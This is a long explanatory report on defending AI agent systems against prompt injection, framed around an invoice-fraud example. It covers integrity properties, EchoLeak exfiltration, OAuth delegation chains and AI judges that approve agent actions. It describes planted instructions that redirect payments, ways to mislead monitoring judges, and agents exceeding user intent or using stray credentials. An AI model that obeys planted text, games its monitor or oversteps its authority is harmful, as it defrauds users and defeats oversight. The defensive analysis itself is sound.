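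P(t, u) = P(t, u′)

A model can also give different outputs by chance, so the comparison has to hold its random choices fixed.

This replaces the question of why an agent acted with a comparison between two runs. An ordinary enforcement point can't test for the property because it checks one request in one run, and whether the text influenced that request depends on what would have happened with different text. Designers can still limit the influence, for example by labelling data as trusted or untrusted and tracking the labels, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) proposes.

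*PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, traces this idea to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work on information flow and Kenneth Biba's 1977 work on integrity. Denning's rules govern where secret information may go, and Biba's apply the same approach to trustworthiness. *SPA* (2026) describes Biba's rule as saying that low-integrity data should not influence actions that need higher-integrity inputs. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined non-interference in terms of a system's behaviour in 1982.

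### Why strict non-interference is too strong

Strict non-interference would make the invoice system useless, because its payments have to depend on bills that arrive from outside. An honest bill for €4,200 should lead to a different payment from an honest bill for €3,900. A system can satisfy strict non-interference only if it pays nothing or pays the same sums whatever the mailbox contains. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) makes this argument about exactly this kind of task, and describes integrity in this sense as something that "a useful agent violates by design".

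Once an agent reads an outside document, software that strictly tracks untrusted data treats everything the agent does afterwards as untrusted and blocks its remaining privileged steps. *APPA* (2026) describes this as stranding the agent.

The traditional remedy is endorsement, an explicit exception that lets a particular piece of untrusted data affect a trusted action. *PerMIT* treats a user's confirmation as an endorsement. This works for occasional decisions if the user can see what they are approving, which Cursor's confirmation window did not allow. Dongol objects that a model determines an agent's behaviour anew for each task, so someone would have to write new exceptions each time.

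Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan, fixed before either agent reads any outside text. The reference agent reads an invoice as data but never obeys instructions in it. The real agent has relative integrity if an attacker can only make it do things the reference agent could also do, given the same trusted inputs and some invoice, possibly a different one.

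Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Dongol considers several instructions that an attacker might hide there:

- An instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well fails the test if the agent obeys it, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice.
- An instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards also fails, because the reference never deletes anything for this task.
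- An instruction to change the payee to Mallory passes. The reference pays whoever the invoice names, so the attacker could have had the same payment by putting Mallory in the payee field.

The test also covers the order of events. If the user can cancel the payment, an attacker must not be able to delay the payment until after the user cancels it, even if the payment is otherwise unchanged.

The test accepts the third instruction even though it is very close to the attack on the invoice system. The reason, according to Dongol, is that an attack that works equally well on the reference exploits a weakness in the plan, and the designer should fix the plan. If the company's plan always checks the account against the register and pays only if they match, the reference never pays an unregistered account, and a system that does so under attack fails the test. If the plan has no such step, the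 system passes and the company still loses its money. Relative integrity therefore establishes that an attacker gained nothing beyond what the plan allowed, so it offers little protection if the plan allows too much.

The integrity test also covers only what an agent does, not what it reveals. In an attack called EchoLeak, an email instructed Microsoft 365 Copilot to put the user's data into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's software then sent the data out by fetching the image. Copilot includes such images even without an attack, so EchoLeak passes the integrity test. Dongol uses a separate test for leaks, and a stricter one that requires the same runs of the reference to reproduce both the leak and the actions. Some attacks pass the integrity and leak tests but fail the stricter one.

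Outside text can also mislead an agent without instructing it, as Wang and Mannby's forged records did. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define a property for this that they call judgment integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the material the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. An attacker adds text δ that should make no difference to the right answer, such as a sentence in a research paper praising the paper. The agent has judgment integrity if, for every such δ,

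J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where ⊕ means adding the text to the material. This is weaker than strict non-interference, because the decision may still depend on the relevant parts of d. It is one of four properties that Qu and colleagues consider necessary. The others require that every action trace back to an authenticated user's instruction, that data go only where it is allowed to, and that tools do only what they declare. None of the eleven defences they reviewed provides all four. CaMeL, the design that Peters-Gill and colleagues used, fully enforces the rules on instructions and data but doesn't protect judgment.

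The difficulty with judgment integrity is deciding which text should not affect a decision. A note that a supplier has changed banks should affect the payment only if it is true, but a false note can be word-for-word identical to a true one, so no analysis of the text alone can distinguish them. The company has to check elsewhere, for instance by calling the supplier on a number it already has.

### Five guarantees

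An attacker who wants a harmful payment can forge the request, exploit an agent with too much authority, divert an agent to another task or mislead it about the task it has. A design for cooperating agents therefore needs a guarantee against each of these, and a fifth for when the others fail:

1. Every message has a known sender, and nobody can alter it on the way. Otherwise, an attacker could send the payments agent a request directly.
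2. Authority never grows along a delegation chain. If A₀ is the user's authority and A₁ to Aₙ are what each agent in turn receives, then Aₙ ⊆ … ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀, meaning that each set of permissions lies within the one before it. Otherwise, an employee who can't approve payments could get one by asking an agent that can.
3. Every action fits the task. An agent that may pay suppliers should not renew a subscription when its task is to pay this week's invoices.
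4. Outside text cannot choose privileged actions. It may supply details that the task calls for, such as an amount, but it may not add an action, remove a check or decide by itself who receives the money.
5. Damage has a limit, and a usable record shows what happened.

Identifying a sender is harder across several organisations than within one. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a client that authenticates an agent platform, which then authenticates a tool. Both authentications are valid, but the client ends up trusting a tool whose identity it never checked. Authority has a similar problem because it passes through a chain of agents, each of which *Bounded Agents* (2026) counts as a separate point of attack.

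Fitting actions to tasks means attaching a purpose to each permission, as *DelegateGuard* (2026) does for work that one agent delegates to another. *Delegation Without Trust* tested a broker, a program that grants agents their permissions, which kept a hijacked agent within its delegated task and added only microseconds of delay.

The false bank details get past the first three guarantees because the senders are genuine, the accounts employee is allowed to approve a €4,200 payment, and paying a supplier's bill is the task. The fourth guarantee, which covers outside text, would stop the attack because the email removed the register check and determined the recipient.

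That guarantee can fail too. A criminal might take over the cleaning firm's real email account, persuade someone in the accounts department that the firm has changed banks, and so get the false account into the register. The system would then treat it as trusted data. The design therefore also needs a limit on damage. OpenAI suggests looking at an agent's maximum completed effect, the most serious result it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. In the invoice system, that is much more than €10,000, because the €10,000 limit applies to each payment. Twenty false bills just under the limit would cost nearly €200,000, and the total is limited only by the company's account balance. A daily limit or human approval for the first payment to any new account would reduce the maximum effect.

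The record of an agent's actions should come from the enforcement points, because a hijacked agent's own account may be false. Silverlock's design links each action to the task, the agent that acted and the person who started the work. To investigate the invoice fraud, the company would also need to link the payment to the email that prompted it. OpenAI adds that responders must be able to stop an agent and revoke its credentials separately, since a stopped agent may already have passed a valid token to another service.

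### Is zero trust enough?

Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, hold that existing zero-trust principles are enough if organisations apply them properly to agents. Anthropic calls zero trust a "proven foundation" and would adapt it by setting permissions for each task and protecting agents' memory. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* adds a principle of least agency, which means giving an agent the narrowest capability that still completes the task. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) sets requirements in five areas: an agent's identity, its behaviour, the data it takes in and produces, the places it can reach, and the response if it goes wrong. The requirements include limits on transactions, automatic halts after repeated failures, and a manual switch that stops an agent in under a second.

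The case for this view is strong. Zero trust already assumes that an attacker is inside the network, so a designer who applies that assumption fully will treat every agent as if an attacker controlled it. NIST's tenets also allow access policies based on behaviour and circumstances as well as identity. The company could therefore set the bank connection to refuse payments to any account that isn't in the register, or any payment without a register check earlier in the session. Either rule would have stopped the use of the false bank details without judging the email.

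But someone has to think of the rule first, and the company needs one for every privileged action. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, agenticmesh's commentary on Anthropic's guide, objects that even with authentication and approved tools, the platform must still decide whether an action belongs in the current task. NIST's seven tenets also don't limit what text may influence a request, so a company can apply them all and still lack the fourth guarantee.

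The Cloud Security Alliance proposes that agents earn autonomy by moving through four levels, from "intern" to "principal". A "junior" agent needs a person's approval for every action. After at least four weeks in which people accept more than 95% of its recommendations, it can become eligible to act first and notify people afterwards. This is a reasonable test of competence, but four weeks of handling genuine invoices gives little evidence of how an agent will handle a forged one. A high acceptance rate may also mean that the reviewers have stopped reading the recommendations. Silverlock warns that people faced with a stream of mostly harmless requests soon approve them by reflex. The framework requires a penetration test before this promotion, but adversarial testing only for the highest level.

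Google would move the trust boundary from the application to each action. In Valente and Zalewski's example, an agent called SalesGenie has access to sales reports and tries to open a highly confidential planning document. The older BeyondCorp check allows this because the agent and its user both have valid credentials and permission to see sales reports. A check on the action itself would also take into account that the user works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast and has no assignment that requires the document.

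The argument for this change is that agents do much more in a session than people do, so permission to use a whole application covers too much. Google reports that early internal deployments have improved its detection of access abuse, though it gives no figures. Other companies may find the change harder. InfoQ (2026) notes that software suppliers would have to let customers control individual actions, standards are still immature, and small security teams would struggle with false alarms and judging intent.

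Checking single actions would make the third guarantee much stronger and could flag the first payment to an unfamiliar account, but it doesn't by itself provide the fourth. If the check relies on what the agent appears to intend, an attacker can use the same planted text to shape how that intent appears. Silverlock would therefore reduce what the agent can do, so there is less to judge. In its example, a finance agent loses its connection to a supplier's support desk before receiving protected data. When a note planted in a ledger later leads the agent to try to send the full account history to that desk, the system refuses.

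In November 2026, IEEE Spectrum published a more basic objection, based on work at Queen's University Belfast. According to Le Fil IA's *Les agents IA mettent à l'épreuve les limites de la sécurité* (2026), an AI-written French summary of the article, a zero-trust design still requires everyone to trust the policy enforcement point. If that component fails or applies a bad policy, every decision that depends on it may be wrong, and a system with a single layer of trust could fail as a whole.

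The Belfast researchers also doubt that anyone can prove an agent followed its instructions. Agents in some systems are instructed to erase earlier records at set points so that old cases don't distort later decisions, but a later query can bring the information back. Errors are also harder to correct when agents act quickly. In two to three seconds, coordinated agents in the team's internal experiment could launch an attack that disconnects devices from a network. Checking every request in real time also takes a lot of computing power. The researchers still think agents can be defended with suitable safeguards.

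They are right that zero trust doesn't eliminate trust. It moves trust from the network to a few components. This is justified because an enforcement point can be a small program with fixed rules that never reads an invoice, so engineers can inspect and test it far more thoroughly than a language model. That justification weakens if the enforcement point uses a language model to judge requests. Even Dongol's computer-checked proofs assume that the plan and the monitor enforcing the rules are trustworthy. The problem of erased records is easier to solve because the host can delete the records itself and start the next task with an empty context.

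Silverlock's design reduces dependence on any one component by using two enforcement points, one in the software that runs the agent's tools and one in the network. A request that exploits a bug in the first still has to get past the second. However, both use the same policy and the same record of what the task may still do. The design blocks actions if that shared system stops working, but an attacker who could change the policy would get past both.

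## Whose authority does an agent act with after several handovers?

To keep authority from growing along the delegation chain in the invoice system, the bank connection needs information on which user the payments agent is working for and how much of that user's authority the agent has received. Many deployed systems provide neither piece of information.

### Shared accounts and forwarded tokens

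In a typical deployment Red Hat describes, each agent uses a fixed name and secret to sign in to an identity provider, the service that confirms identities and issues tokens. The token it gets back contains nothing about the user, and neither do its calls to other agents and tools. The bank connection could therefore check only the payments agent's own limit, not whether the agent was working for the accounts employee or for an intern with no right to approve anything.

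Tools further down the chain sometimes rely on one shared API token with broad access. The company then cannot tell even which agent made a call, and it cannot cut off one agent without cutting off all the others.

Other systems keep the user's identity by forwarding the user's token unchanged from agent to agent, so every agent can do everything the token allows. The records agent only needs to read the supplier register, but it would hold a token that could also authorise payments. Red Hat adds that services often accept any valid token without checking its purpose.

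People also share their passwords with agents, or run agents on their computers under their own accounts. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, points out that security staff have been fighting such habits for decades. The habits persist because a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working. Agents make them more dangerous because an agent may try unexpected routes to its goal and use forgotten credentials it finds on the way.

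### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for someone else. In impersonation, the program receives a credential that makes it indistinguishable from the user, so the bank connection would log a payment by the accounts employee. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the credential identifies both parties, so the log would show a payment by the payments agent on the employee's behalf.

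The issuer can limit impersonation by restricting the credential to certain operations or to a single use. But impersonation still prevents the company from having separate rules for agents. If the company let employees pay a new supplier but forbade agents to do so, the bank connection could not apply that rule, because every agent would look like an employee. An investigator also could not tell afterwards whether a person or an agent had made the payment.

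The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used sign-in standards. Its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends replacing impersonation with delegation. This change is hardest to make for agents that operate a browser, because they click through websites as a person would and so bypass the controls that companies place on connections between programs.

### Token exchange, step by step

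OAuth is the standard that lets a program use someone's account without their password. An authorization server issues the program an access token, which the program presents to the service it is calling. The token's scope lists the permitted operations, and its audience is the service that should accept it. In zero-trust terms, the authorization server acts as a policy decision point, and the service that checks the token as a policy enforcement point.

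Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next call. In the invoice system, it could work like this:

1. The accounts employee signs in, and the authorization server gives the orchestrator a token with the employee as its subject. The token can also name the orchestrator as a party allowed to act for the employee.
2. Before calling the payments agent, the orchestrator sends the server the employee's token and a token that proves its own identity. It asks for a new token with the payments agent as the audience and a narrower scope.
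3. The server authenticates the orchestrator, validates both tokens and checks that its policy allows the request.
4. The server issues a short-lived token. The subject is still the employee, and an "actor" field identifies the orchestrator.
5. The payments agent exchanges this token for one that the bank connection will accept. The payments agent is now the current actor, and the orchestrator's name moves to a second actor field nested inside the first.
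6. The bank connection checks the token's signature, expiry, audience and scope before it makes the payment.

If the orchestrator sends only the employee's token and no proof of its own identity, the standard's example treats the request as impersonation. The orchestrator should request a separate token for each service, because a request that lists several scopes and several services asks for every scope at every service. For example, a request for read and change scopes at both the notes file and the register would include permission to change the register.

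The standard allows the server to narrow the scope at each exchange but does not require this. It also requires services to base their decisions only on the subject, the current actor and the token's other main fields. Jones and colleagues describe the earlier actors in the nested record as "informational only". If the orchestrator has a lower limit than the payments agent, the authorization server must write that limit into the scope when it issues the token, because the bank connection will not derive it from the orchestrator's name.

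### Tokens that holders can narrow

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every handover. With a capability token, which grants a permission to whoever holds it, the holder can add a restriction without contacting anyone. One well-known type, the macaroon, uses a keyed hash H, a function that anyone with the key can compute but nobody can run backwards to recover the key. The service that will accept the token keeps a secret key K and issues a token with an identifier and a signature:

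s₀ = H(K, identifier)

To add a condition c₁, such as "no more than €4,800", the orchestrator uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

s₁ = H(s₀, c₁)

The agent that adds condition c₁ passes on the identifier, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. The payments agent can add another condition, c₂, by computing s₂ = H(s₁, c₂), but it cannot remove c₁, because that would require s₀. The service recomputes the signatures from K and accepts the token only if the final signature matches and every condition holds. Each added condition is another test to pass, so a holder can only narrow what the token permits.

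The drawback is that the issuer learns of a token's handovers only when someone uses the token, and even then the token's conditions may not show who added them.

Many designers try to keep control by forbidding further delegation or limiting the number of handovers. Karp (2026) argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that this makes systems less secure. In Karp's example, a user who can query and update a database needs to run a query through a program they only half trust. The user wants to grant it only query permission but has reached the handover limit, so they share their own credential instead. The program can now make updates too, and nobody can tell from the log whether the program or the user took an action.

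Karp proposes asking people not to delegate, letting them record a reason when they do, and reviewing the exceptions. This relies on most people wanting to follow the policy, which is a reasonable assumption for staff but less reasonable for an agent that may be acting on an attacker's text. For agents, the safer part of the proposal is narrowing a token's permissions before passing it on, because the agent can then never give away more authority than it had.

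### Theft, expiry and revocation

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST warns that people often leave such tokens unprotected in settings files and logs. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to its holder. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the agent sends a new statement signed with its private key. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce that statement. DPoP does not protect against a hijacked agent, because that agent still has its private key.

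Giving a token a short lifetime limits the damage if it is stolen. Jones and colleagues give an example of a token that lasts 60 seconds. Long tasks can last longer than such a token, so the agent needs a way to renew it, but South cautions that renewal should not leave the agent with more access than it still needs.

Revoking a token doesn't automatically revoke others obtained from it. The standard treats an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't firmly link the new token to the old one. Suppose the company closes the employee's account just after the orchestrator receives a 60-second token. If the payments agent exchanges that token in its last second for another 60-second token, the bank connection will accept the new one until almost two minutes after the account closed. Each further handover could add another minute. The authorization server can prevent this by checking the user's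 status at every exchange and never issuing a token that outlasts the one it replaces, but the standard leaves both to whoever builds the system.

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) addresses the same delay between separate systems by letting one system immediately notify others that a session has ended or a credential has changed. DeCock (2026), an engineer at the identity software company Duende, explains in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, a review of new standards, that the original profile left implementers many choices. OpenID Foundation members were due to vote in early October on a stricter version meant to make different products work together.

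### The intersection rule

An agent should be able to do only what the user, every agent in the chain and the task all allow. Let U be the actions the user may authorise, T the actions the task calls for, and P₁ to Pₙ the actions that each agent in the chain may take or request. The effective authority is the intersection of these sets:

E = U ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ ∩ T

Suppose the company raises the payments agent's limit from €10,000 to €50,000 so that the agent can also work for the finance director. The accounts employee may still approve no more than €10,000. The task is to pay one invoice of €4,800 to a named supplier, the cleaning firm. The effect of the rule depends on how much of this the bank connection takes into account:

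| What the bank connection checks | Largest payment it allows | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The payments agent's limit only | €50,000 | Anyone |
| The user's limit as well | €10,000 | Anyone |
| The user's limit, the agents' limits and the task | €4,800 | The cleaning firm |

If the bank connection checks only the agent's limit, the payments agent is a confused deputy, and the employee can use it to pay five times what they are allowed to approve. Checking the user's limit as well prevents this, but a hijacked agent can still send €10,000 to a stranger. The full rule allows only the €4,800 payment.

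P has to include what an agent may request, because the orchestrator has no access to the bank. If P covered only what each agent could do itself, the intersection would be empty and the system could never pay anyone. The orchestrator therefore needs a limit on the payments it may request, separate from its other permissions.

To enforce the rule, the bank connection must also record that the agent has used a token. Otherwise, a token for one payment of €4,800 would allow a second identical payment.

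No single component needs information about the whole chain. If the authorization server starts with U ∩ T and intersects the result with the next agent's permissions at each exchange, the last token contains exactly E. A macaroon's conditions can achieve the same result, provided that someone adds every necessary one.

Ordinary OAuth scopes are too crude for this, since a scope is usually a short label such as "payments". Huang and colleagues criticised OAuth in 2025 for coarse, static permissions that cannot handle agents' complex delegations. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published in 2023, partly addresses this criticism by letting a token carry structured details, such as an amount and a payee. Transaction Tokens, a draft standard, would carry similar details through a company's internal services, along with the transaction's purpose and the identity of whoever started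 it.

### A false fact inside the permitted scope

The intersection rule limits what an agent can do but doesn't check whether the facts behind the request are true. If the token names the cleaning firm but not its account number, a payment to the attacker's account may still appear to match the task. The token should therefore include the account number, but this only helps if the number comes from a reliable source. If the authorization server takes it from the supplier register, the forged change-of-bank notice has no effect. But if the orchestrator supplies it from the intake agent's report, the server will issue a correctly signed, narrowly limited token for paying the attacker.

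A bill for work that nobody did would still pass if it had the right account number, but the rule would limit the loss to €4,800.

The delegation record would do little to help an investigator find the cause. It would show authority passing from the employee to the orchestrator and then to the payments agent. The intake agent would not appear, because it supplied a report and never acted on the bank's side of the chain. The malicious text travelled separately, from the email to the intake agent to the orchestrator. The company therefore needs separate records of authority and provenance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list both as areas of interest in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper. They would link each agent's actions to its identity and separately track where its prompts and data came from.

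### Tasks whose scope nobody knows in advance

In practice, the employee asks the system to pay this week's invoices before anyone has read them, so nobody can yet list what the task will require. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, but they do not answer the question.

The company could grant broad permission at the start, which South considers at odds with least privilege. It could also have the agents ask for each permission as they need it, but South expects users to face thousands of such requests. NIST compares the resulting reflexive approvals to attacks in which criminals send sign-in prompts until a tired user accepts one. AI companies are working on what NIST calls "flight plans", which a user approves as a whole before the agent starts.

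A draft called the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge would request approval only for actions that a service considers sensitive. DeCock illustrates it with an agent that is about to make a $5,000 transfer:

1. The agent sends the request to the bank, which refuses it and returns a signed description of the transfer.
2. The agent passes the description to the user's application, which sends it to the authorization server. The signature exposes any change made on the way.
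3. The authorization server decides who should approve the transfer. This could be the user, another person or a compliance department.
4. After approval, the server issues a token for that exact transfer.
5. The agent repeats the request with the new token, and the bank checks that the two match.

The bank decides what needs approval, and a hijacked agent cannot show the approver a different payment from the one it requested. This is better than having the agent ask its user to confirm, because the bank cannot verify the user's answer. But if the agent requests a payment to an attacker's account, the approver will see an accurate description of that payment and must notice that the account is wrong. The draft is still at an early stage.

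For the invoice system, a mixture would probably work best. The employee's request could authorise the agents to read the mailbox and the register, and the authorization server could issue a separate token for each payment once the invoice matches an open order. Each payment token's scope would then depend on the company's records, and a person would need to review only the exceptions.

When an agent serves several people, as in a group chat, using the permissions of the person who asked could reveal information that others in the group are not allowed to see. Using only the permissions that everyone shares would avoid this but might leave the agent unable to do much. South found no popular protocol that supports shared agents.

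### Chains that cross organisations

South thinks existing OAuth standards work well inside one trust domain, such as a company that runs its own authorization server, but may not be enough when a chain crosses into another domain. A partner has no reason to accept tokens from a server it doesn't know, and the company may not want to share details of its internal systems with the partner.

The standard OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains adds an intermediate step. Suppose the invoice system uses a credit agency's agent to check new suppliers. The orchestrator requests a short-lived grant from the company's authorization server, addressed to the agency's authorization server. The agency's server validates the grant and issues a token for the agency's service. The agency then knows who made the original request and what they were allowed to do, and that the company's server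 confirmed both.

A related draft would start from the company's internal Transaction Token and remove whatever the agency doesn't need. This protects the company's privacy but shortens the record the agency receives. To trace a request from end to end, investigators would need logs from both sides and some way to match them.

The agency also has to trust that the company's server applied the intersection rule, since it cannot see the earlier handovers. The format of the record is also unsettled. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to describe delegated actors across different types of token.

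### Standards for agent identity in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth, has made the most progress on chains of handovers. DeCock reports that its steering group has approved the standard for chaining across domains. Transaction Tokens were in the OAuth working group's final review in June 2026, according to the group's document list, IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*. Another IETF group has adopted a draft about agents, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which applies existing standards to them. The July version, by Kasselman and others (2026), recommends OAuth for delegation and Transaction Tokens for reducing risk.

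Proposals to make narrowing along agent chains a standard feature are less advanced. In June the list included drafts on tokens that narrow at each handover, on cryptographic proof of the chain of actors, and on revoking an agent's authority. All three were individual submissions, which anyone can make and have no official standing. An August draft by Kumar (2026) combines narrowing with holder-bound tokens but leaves audit storage and policy languages to other specifications. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts for the OAuth group alone. Companies can already use token exchange, structured permissions and holder-bound tokens, but they have to write the narrowing policy themselves.

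NIST's work is mostly guidance on how to use such standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the consultancy IDMWORKS. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues came out the same month and proposed building working examples with commercial products. It drew more than 600 formal responses. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk listed for 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) still described the project as planned. The first phase would cover agents inside an organisation and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help a company decide whether to trust the credit agency's agent.

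In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. The guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its series on agent identity.

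The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that agents and their users expect fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing. Its AuthZEN specification gives software a common way to check with an external policy decision point whether an action is allowed. Companies could change one policy without rewriting every agent and tool, but they would still have to decide what that policy should be.

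## Can each action be judged at the moment it is taken?

A token that authorizes one exact payment helps only if some component can decide, when the request arrives, whether that payment belongs to the task. Google proposes making this decision for every action. In *Beyond Zero*, published in May 2026, Valente and Zalewski combine fixed rules with an AI system that judges the actions those rules allow. This would make it harder for an agent to use a valid permission for the wrong purpose. But an attacker can mislead the AI system too, and every false alarm interrupts somebody's work.

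### Fixed rules below, AI judgement above

Beyond Zero decides whether a person or an agent may take one action on one resource, such as opening a particular document, whereas BeyondCorp controlled access to a whole application. The same policy applies whether the request comes through a web page, an API or MCP. Valente and Zalewski are especially concerned about agents that receive all of their user's permissions, which are often broader than even the user needs.

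The fixed rules, called the "floor", apply to every request, and engineers can check in advance what they permit. Above them is the "ceiling", a reasoning engine that evaluates each action in context and adds obstacles when it looks unusual or risky. An agent can take an action only if both the fixed rules and the engine allow it. An error in the engine may therefore block a legitimate action, but it should not permit one that the fixed rules forbid.

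The design has four components:

- Autonomous governance uses AI to build a model of the company from its personnel, project and document records. The model covers who people are, what each resource contains and what everyone is working on.
- Event intake collects records of activity from servers, users' devices and agents. For agents, these include prompts, plans and tool calls.
- The reasoning engine decides whether an action is safe and returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny or challenge.
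- The challenge infrastructure carries out challenges and containments.

A challenge requires more evidence before the action can go ahead. The user may have to give a reason, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. A containment lasts longer and removes some or all of the user's or agent's access. Passing a challenge can lift some containments, but others stay until the security team has interviewed the user and their manager.

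An access check has to finish quickly, and a language model would take too long to read a document and its reader's recent history for every request. AI models therefore do most of the reasoning in advance, reducing the records to short attributes, such as "highly confidential" for a document or "works on customers A, B and C" for an employee. When someone requests access, the engine only has to compare these attributes. A slower analysis looks at longer patterns, such as a person opening far more files than their colleagues, and can trigger containment within minutes. That is soon enough to interrupt someone copying thousands of files, but probably too late to stop a single bank transfer.

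Valente and Zalewski give the example of an administrator who looks up basic questions about a system they should already understand. The AI records this as an attribute that indicates risk. When the account then starts a rapid series of powerful operations, the engine finds the attribute, stops the operation and asks for a touch of the security key. This would stop a thief who has only the password. It would do less against a hijacked agent, because the real user could touch the key without noticing what the agent was about to do.

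### The SalesGenie example

The fullest example in the paper concerns SalesGenie, the sales agent that passes the older check when it tries to open a strategic planning document. The new check goes further:

1. The engine looks up the user, who works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast. The user's risk score has risen because of recent attempts to open unrelated material.
2. It looks up the document, which has the highest level of confidentiality because someone could use it for insider trading. Normally only the strategy and finance teams open it.
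3. It finds a policy that requires a matching work assignment for such documents. The user has none, so the verdict is a challenge.
4. The user must confirm that they want the agent to open the document, and then get approval from the team that owns it.
5. Meanwhile, a slower analysis examines the user's recent activity. In the example, the user fails the challenges, the analysis finds signs of data theft, and the system contains the user.

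The system would make most containment decisions automatically and send only a tiny share to a human reviewer.

SalesGenie is a fairly easy case because the document has nothing to do with the user's job. The invoice attack is harder to judge because the payments agent pays a known supplier an ordinary sum, as the accounts employee asked. The engine could still detect that the company had never paid this account before and issue a challenge. It would be better to ask whoever maintains the supplier register to confirm the payment, because that person can check the account number, while the employee may recognise only the supplier's name.

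The paper describes a design and reports no error rates, so readers cannot tell how often the engine would miss an attack or challenge legitimate work. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) announced the project in July and promised more papers with data from its use. No second paper appears to have been published by early December. Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva quoted by InfoQ, calls the first paper "aspirational" and points out that Google has not built all the components.

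### How an attacker could mislead the judge

The reasoning engine uses agents' logs and attributes drawn from documents, and an attacker may be able to get text into either. *MetaPermit*, discussed below, warns that a well-crafted prompt injection could cause a language model acting as a judge to authorise a transfer. Some readers of Google's paper objected to using AI for access control at all, because the same request might get different verdicts on different days.

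The usual reply is that the fixed rules still apply. If an attacker completely controls the judge, J includes every action and F ∩ J equals F, so the company is no worse off than with the fixed rules alone. This is a good reason to keep the rules, but they don't protect against harmful actions that they allow. Every step of the invoice attack was in F, so only the judge might have stopped it.

The fixed rules can also depend on AI. Valente and Zalewski's fixed rules and reasoning engine both use attributes that AI models extract from company records. If text planted in a planning document led a model to label the document "public", a rule protecting highly confidential documents would work as written and still let SalesGenie open it.

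*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes a similar failure in a banking agent. A policy generator derives a new set of permissions, called a policy, from each user request, and an enforcement point applies it. During long sessions, the system replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary keeps the attacker's account number, the new policy can permit a payment to that account that the old policy refused. The summariser and the policy generator work normally, and the enforcement point correctly applies a policy that the attacker has influenced.

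Valente and Zalewski expect mature versions of the engine to waive some challenges when the risk seems low. The judge could then remove safeguards as well as add them, so an attacker who misled it could leave a company without the full protection of its rules. An attacker might also mislead the judge into blocking honest agents, and the fixed rules don't limit how often the judge can do this.

### Limiting what the judge reads

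One way to protect a judge is to keep the attacker's text away from it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the tools returned. If the agent follows instructions in a file to send secret settings to an outside address, the judge does not receive the file, but the attempt to send out secrets the user did not mention is enough for it to block the call.

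The judge therefore can't tell where a value came from. If an agent cancels a job by its number, for example, it may have looked the number up or made it up. In the invoice system, the judge would see a request to pay this week's invoices and a payment of €4,200 in the cleaning firm's name. Both would look normal, because the judge would not see the forged notice that supplied the account number.

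Actions are also harder to judge when one agent delegates to another, because the orchestrator's instruction looks like the user's own request to a judge monitoring the specialist agent. The work therefore appears fully authorised. To address this, Anthropic runs the judge when the orchestrator delegates a task, while the user's words are still available for comparison. It runs the judge again when the specialist finishes, in case something the specialist read has hijacked it. This second check reviews everything the specialist did, but it can only attach a warning to the results.

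In Anthropic's first tests, the judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a request to pay this week's invoices doesn't specify what the agent may do if a supplier's details change.

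Later tests give a better idea of how much a judge helps against planted instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without the judge, so the judge had little to stop. A comparable review mode had a clearer effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the attack success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%. The attacks were written to work against an older Claude model, and an attacker who studied the judge might do better.

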